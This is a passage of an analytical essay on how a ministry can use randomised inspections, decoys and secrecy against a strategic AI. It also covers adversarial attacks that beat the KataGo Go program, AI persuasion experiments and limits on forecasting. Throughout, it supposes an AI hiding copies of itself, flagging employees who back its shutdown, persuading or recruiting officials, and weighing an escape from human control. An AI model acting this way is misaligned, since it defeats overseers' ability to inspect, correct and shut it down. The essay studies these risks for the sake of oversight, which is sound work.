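Choosing the right odds takes some calculation. Suppose the ministry has one inspection team and two data centres where an AI might hide a copy of itself. A hidden copy would do 3 units of damage at the large site and 1 at the small site, but none if the team is there that day. The AI knows the odds the ministry uses but not which site the team will visit on a given day.

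If the team goes to the large site with probability p, the expected damage is

large site: 3(1 − p)

small site: p.

The AI will choose whichever is higher, so the ministry does best by making them equal. That happens when p is 75%.

| Ministry's schedule | AI's best plan | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the sites | Use the large site when the team is at the small one | 3 |
| Toss a fair coin | Use the large site | 1.5 |
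| Always guard the large site | Use the small site | 1 |
| Guard the large site 75% of the time | Either site | 0.75 |

Randomness helps only if the odds reflect each site's value, since tossing a fair coin is worse than always guarding the large site. For sites worth a and b, the team should guard the first with probability a/(a + b), which limits the expected damage to ab/(a + b).

The result of each roll has to stay secret. If the AI learned each day where the team was going, it would use the other site, and the expected damage would double to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5.

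Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using the ARMOR program for this kind of problem in August 2007, first to place road checkpoints and later to assign dog patrols. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues report that the police had previously opened each checkpoint on alternate days. ARMOR instead calculates the odds of using each possible arrangement, of which there were 784 for the dog patrols alone. It assumes that attackers can watch long enough to learn those odds, and it allows for several types of attacker and for differences in the damage they could do.

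In ARMOR's own scoring, three dog teams placed with weighted odds did better than six placed with equal odds. It is much harder to tell whether the airport became safer. Police arrested several people at the checkpoints, typically for carrying weapons in their cars, but Pita and colleagues caution that this wasn't a controlled experiment. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, who developed a way to evaluate the system, warn that computer scientists' usual tests may be largely irrelevant to systems like this one.

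Milind Tambe, one of ARMOR's developers, told the trade press that attackers who stole the program and all its inputs still couldn't work out the schedule. In *Police behaving predictably*, he compares the task to correctly guessing the rolls of fifty dice. The randomness wouldn't protect the airport if attackers stole the finished schedule.

### False evidence

False signals can leave a forecaster worse off than if it knew nothing, whereas secrecy and randomness can only deprive it of information. Suppose the ministry starts booking decoy minibuses on half of the mornings that would otherwise have had neither an inspection nor a minibus. Minibuses now appear on 60% of mornings without an inspection, and the chance of an inspection when the AI sees a minibus falls from 63% to 36%.

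| What the AI does | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Uses the bookings before the decoys begin | 0.14 |
| Ignores the bookings | 0.21 |
| Uses them without knowing about the decoys | 0.25 |
| Uses them and knows how common decoys are | 0.20 |

The ministry pays for minibuses it doesn't use, as decoys. These work best while the AI doesn't suspect them, and they can backfire. If decoy bookings never name a driver and the AI notices this, it will forecast slightly better than it did before the decoys began, because it can infer from each decoy it recognises that no inspection is coming.

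Individuals can also mislead a model by changing the features it uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury chooses a rule for classifying people. The Contestant learns about the rule and can change her features before the Jury applies it, but each change has some downside for her. The Jury wants to classify her correctly according to her original features. Her changes alter the model's inputs but not the correct classification, unlike a loan decision that pushes someone into default, which changes the outcome being predicted. The paper connects the problem to *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

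Suppose an AI looks for employees who would support shutting it down. It has found that they normally write more than six critical messages a month, so it flags anyone who does. Employees learn the rule, and each is willing to hold back up to five messages to avoid being flagged. Someone who would normally write ten now writes six, so the AI misses her.

The AI can correct for this if it knows how many messages people are willing to hold back. It lowers the limit to one message. Anyone who would normally write up to six can meet that limit by holding back five or fewer, while anyone who would normally write seven or more would have to hold back at least six, which is more than they are willing to do. The rule again separates the two groups perfectly, but loyal employees now have to censor themselves too. The correction fails if the AI's opponents are willing to hold back more messages than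 its supporters. If people lose nothing by holding back, everyone will do it and the AI will learn nothing from the messages.

With many features, the Jury may be unable to find the best rule. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method can always find even a locally optimal rule. Their proof concerns the hardest cases, and real ones may be as easy as counting messages.

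### How people learned to beat a superhuman Go program

An opponent can also look for mistakes that a model already makes. The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a Go program published in 2019, was far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program specifically to beat it. That program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's neural network would respond in any position.

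The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the corrected version. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

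This *cyclic attack* won 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, with 4,096 "visits" to possible positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker was otherwise a weak player that human amateurs could beat.

People could also use the trick. A Go expert on the research team learned it by studying the attacker's games, then won, without help from a computer, more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people later used cyclic attacks to beat several other Go programs.

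Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo had looked close to omniscient about Go to those users. It stopped looking that way because they learned about the weaknesses, not because it played any worse.

KataGo's developers responded by adding cyclic positions to its training, which soon made it almost immune to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved version at 4,096 visits.

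Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They continued to attack KataGo as its developers added more positions to its training. They put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to resist. They also trained a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the old design had caused the weakness. Each defence failed against a newly trained attacker.

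| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| More added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original ring. Human players could easily see how to defend against all of them, but the programs didn't generalise from one variation to the next.

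The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any single known attack took little computing. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. People who discover a flaw in a strategic AI that keeps learning may therefore be able to use it only a few times.

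People might also struggle to find a weakness in a strategic AI. The Go researchers could practise against a fixed copy of the program as often as they liked, but a ministry can't replay a negotiation thousands of times. Engineers with a copy of the AI could run such a search, but they would also have to simulate the people and institutions around it. The Go expert's success against programs the expert had no inside access to is more encouraging, because it suggests that people could find a weakness in one system and use it against another.

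### The cost of being hard to predict

Better forecasters gradually defeat secrecy and false signals. An AI that reads more evidence needs fewer leaks to uncover a secret, and one that has seen many decoys gets better at recognising them. A fair die remains just as hard to predict, so randomness is the most dependable of the three methods against a very capable AI, provided that people act on the roll.

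Inspectors may not follow the dice. With the 75% schedule, the dice will pick the small site on two consecutive days a little more than once in every twenty working days. An inspector who thinks that looks like a mistake may roll again. If she always does, the AI learns that the team will be at the large site on the day after any visit to the small one, and it can hide a copy at the small site that day without risk.

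ARMOR lets officers force or forbid a checkpoint, because they may have intelligence the program lacks. Pita and colleagues warn that frequent changes could undo the benefit of the calculated odds. The program alerts officers when they override a likely arrangement or force an unlikely one, but it doesn't stop them.

Many decisions shouldn't be random, and an institution that tried to be unpredictable in everything would soon be useless to its own members. A judge who decided cases by rolling dice would be hard to bribe or predict, but also unjust. Hospitals need to know who is working tomorrow, and businesses need to know what the law will be next year. Even decoy inspections can waste the time of employees who prepare for them.

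The ministry can instead randomise a few choices, such as where and when to inspect, and keep the rest predictable. It can announce that it will shut down any AI that hides a copy of itself, and it can publish the odds of an inspection at each site. It only has to keep that day's random selection secret until the inspectors arrive.

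## Succeeding without an accurate forecast

If the ministry rolls a die at dawn to decide whether to inspect, an AI can't foresee the result, but it may not need to. It could persuade the official in charge to call off the inspections, try to hide copies at a hundred sites instead of one, or choose a plan that works whether or not the inspectors come.

An AI that can change what people do needs to know less about what they would have done otherwise, provided its influence is strong enough. For comparison, someone who sets her heating each evening from the weather forecast will be cold if the night is colder than predicted. A thermostat needs no forecast, because it measures the temperature and turns on the boiler when the house cools, but the boiler must be powerful enough for the coldest night.

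Influence, like a self-fulfilling forecast, can make an AI look more perceptive than it is. If it can persuade an undecided director to sign a contract 95% of the time, it can predict with 95% confidence that she will sign, without understanding her well.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants had a typed conversation about one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. They rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

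The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters could research the issues, practised on real participants beforehand and competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the second experiment, they had a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. The researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages.

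| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Effect compared with the full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points lower |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points lower |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points lower |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The full-speed AI moved opinions about 14 points further than the control conversation did. In the third experiment, the canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved opinions 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than the AI.

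Speed seems to explain much of this lead. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for it, the AI had no detectable lead over people. This evidence is partly correlational, and slowing the AI changed both its message length and its delay, so the claims themselves may not explain the whole lead. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

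An AI can persuade people without an accurate picture of them. o3 persuaded about half of its human targets while asking them almost nothing. In the three experiments on policy, every model had the same basic instruction to persuade by providing information. One explanation the researchers leave open is that a person who hears more claims is more likely to hear the one that matters to her, so the AI doesn't have to know beforehand which one that is. Another is that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

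The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. On average, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more than the control group, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21p more than the control group. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave after talking to Claude also gave more.

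These effects faded. In a follow-up survey a median of ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Short-lived persuasion could be enough for an AI that needs a committee's votes within days, but an AI that needs an official to stay loyal through years of preparation would have to keep persuading her.

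Even a large average shift may not be enough. If a committee member votes for a proposal whenever her support exceeds 50 points, a 14-point shift changes her vote if she starts at 40 but not if she starts at 20. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers about matters in which they had little at stake. An engineer guarding a switch may refuse to have the conversation at all, or ask a colleague she trusts. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute described an AI agent that put social pressure on a software maintainer but did not achieve its goal.

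### Trying many times

One failed attempt matters less if the AI can approach someone else. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%.

The AI can't predict which of the hundred people will agree, and a forecast that any particular person will agree would probably be wrong. It can still expect about three successes. With ten thousand attempts, it could expect about 300, give or take 17.

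The calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that the AI sends everyone the same message, which is equally likely to work on 6% of people or on nobody. The average success rate is still 3%, but the chance of any success in a hundred attempts is only about 50%. Sending the message to another thousand people would barely help, because if it works on nobody, they will all ignore it too.

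A failed attempt can also stop the AI from trying again. If 1% of the people who refuse raise an alarm that ends the campaign, each attempt has a 3% chance of succeeding and about a 1% chance of ending the campaign. The AI then succeeds before the alarm about 76% of the time, even with no limit on how many people it can try. If 10% of those who refuse raise the alarm, this falls to 24%. A fraudster can work through a long list of strangers because most of them just delete the message, but an AI looking for an accomplice inside one security team has only a few people to try, and they talk to one another.

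Approaching many people doesn't help if the plan needs one particular person. It also makes the AI look less than omniscient, because most of the people it approaches will have seen it fail.

### Plans that work either way

An AI can also choose a *robust plan*, one that gives an acceptable result whatever other people do. Suppose a risky plan is worth 100 if a forecast about a minister is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a robust plan is worth 70 in either case. The risky plan is better on average only if the forecast has more than a 70% chance of being right.

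The AI therefore only needs to know whether the true probability is above or below 70%. If it knew in advance whether the minister would behave as forecast, it could choose the better plan each time, which would raise its average from 70 to 91 when p is 70%. It gains less from forecasting well when its fallback is better. If the robust plan scored 95, perfect foresight would add only 3.5.

An overconfident AI chooses the risky plan too often. If it believes the minister is 80% likely to behave as forecast when the true probability is 60%, it gives up a guaranteed 70 for a plan that averages 60 and fails four times in ten.

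This can happen even if the AI's estimates are unbiased. Suppose it considers twenty risky plans, each with a true 60% chance of working, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, the plan that looks best will seem to have a 79% chance of working. The AI then picks it over the robust plan, because the plan that looks best among many tends to be one it has overestimated. A careful planner would correct for this by lowering its highest estimates, but it would need to know how large its errors usually are.

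An AI considering whether to try to escape human control has a similar choice if it can do tolerably well by continuing to cooperate. Overconfidence would make it more likely to try and fail. A failed attempt could do a lot of damage, but it would also warn people while they could still respond.

### Poker without reading the opponent

A robust plan against an opponent must hold up even when the opponent looks for its weak points. In matching pennies, Tom can do this by tossing a fair coin, but he only breaks even. In games where some moves are plain mistakes, equilibrium play can also win when the opponent makes them.

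Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, feather, which loses to the other three. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability breaks even on average against anyone who avoids feather, and gains a point whenever her opponent plays it. If he plays it in one round out of ten, she wins an average of 0.1 points a round without having to notice the habit.

Poker players can make many such mistakes, most of them far harder to spot. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet any amount they have. It had learned by playing against copies of itself, gradually choosing a move more often if that move would have earned more in earlier hands. During a game it also searched ahead, considering a few ways opponents might continue.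 It assumed the same few ways for every opponent and didn't adjust to individual habits.

In theory, an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average in a two-player game where one side's gains are the other's losses. That guarantee doesn't extend to six players, so Pluribus's success was a finding about poker as people actually play it. As with Tom's coin, playing this way means missing the chance to exploit an opponent's habits.

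This seems hard to apply to a government. A program can play poker against itself millions of times because the game has fixed rules, a known set of moves and an agreed measure of winning. A losing ministry could change the law or cut off the electricity, and a program that had never practised against those moves would have no strategy for them.

### Looking infallible by selection

Someone with no forecasting skill can look infallible to a person who sees only some of their forecasts. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. If a swindler sends a different set to each of 1,024 people, exactly one will receive ten correct forecasts, and another ten will receive nine. He can then offer to sell an eleventh forecast to the person who received ten correct ones, but it will be no better than a coin toss.

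She has some protection if she starts out sceptical enough. If she thought that one forecaster in a million was infallible and the rest were guessing, ten correct predictions should raise her estimate of the chance that this one is infallible to only about one in a thousand. If a newspaper tracks her down and prints her story, its readers get even less evidence, because one person would have received ten correct predictions whatever the swindler knew.

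This can happen without anyone intending it. If a thousand forecasting systems guess at random on the same ten yes-or-no questions, there is a 62% chance that at least one will get them all right, and the public is most likely to hear about that one.

A forecaster can also honestly improve its public record by choosing which questions to answer. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on a tenth of questions and 60% of the time on the rest. If it publishes only the first group, its published forecasts are 99% accurate, while its accuracy over all questions is 64%. Knowing when not to publish a forecast is a skill, and someone who asks only about the published questions can rely on the answers. But she can learn very little from the record about the other forecasts, which the AI may still have to use in its plans. She would learn more by choosing the questions herself and making the AI commit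 to all its answers before any outcome is known.

### Are people already near the limit?

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people already forecast and persuade nearly as well as possible. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

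*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, lists these among the predictions that events have falsified or soon will. That is premature for forecasting, because AI systems have roughly matched the best human forecasters, and the highest achievable accuracy may still be only slightly above that level.

Alexander treats forecasting as a test case for other skills. If AI levels off near the best humans at forecasting, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion and research too, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving, he would expect it to keep improving at other skills as well. In summer 2026, he expected a decisive answer within two years.

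In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Daniel Reeves disputes the inference. He also expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting in the next couple of years, because he thinks most events are about as chaotic as next month's weather. But he expects it to far surpass people at most other things. He thinks a plateau in forecasting would reveal no more about AI than its failure to beat children at Candy Land, a board game of pure luck, but he tentatively accepts persuasion as a meaningful test.

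A study Reeves co-wrote, which is part of his evidence for a ceiling, found that prediction markets were only slightly better than simple statistical models at forecasting American sports results and film revenues. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched. On sports, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than always saying 50%, while on Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, the professionals beat a simple baseline by 0.13.

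He then gives admittedly rough estimates of how much forecasts could still improve. If good forecasters have put a market at 50% for an event that will happen, the best possible AI would on average assign it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which earlier advance he uses as a guide. That edge would be valuable to a gambler, but it is far from omniscience.

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they don't quite refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed a similar test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. Giving away part of £1, as in the newer experiments, is even weaker evidence. The newer experiments also didn't let human persuaders paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, so they didn't test how well a team of people with simple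 tools could do.

But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks, and in these conversations it seems to have mattered a great deal. Coached debaters could match the AI only when it wrote at their pace. That result fits the idea that people argue about as well as is possible at 55 words every 90 seconds, but a strategic AI would have no reason to keep to that pace.

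Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have answered the 2026 results directly. *At a glance*, their guide to their main essays up to August 2026, lists no title that refers to either subject. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan defends the broader thesis that many bottlenecks separate what AI can do from its effects on the world, and that those effects will take decades. That thesis could be true even if both predictions failed.

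A better test of the persuasion claim would need people to lose something they cared about. An AI could bring that about by persuading someone to sacrifice her interests knowingly, or by misleading her about what they are. Language models have already argued people into wrong answers on paid quizzes, which cost them some of their earnings. An engineer who let an AI out because she believed it was safe would be making the same kind of mistake, and the AI would not have needed to persuade her to act against what she saw as her own interests.
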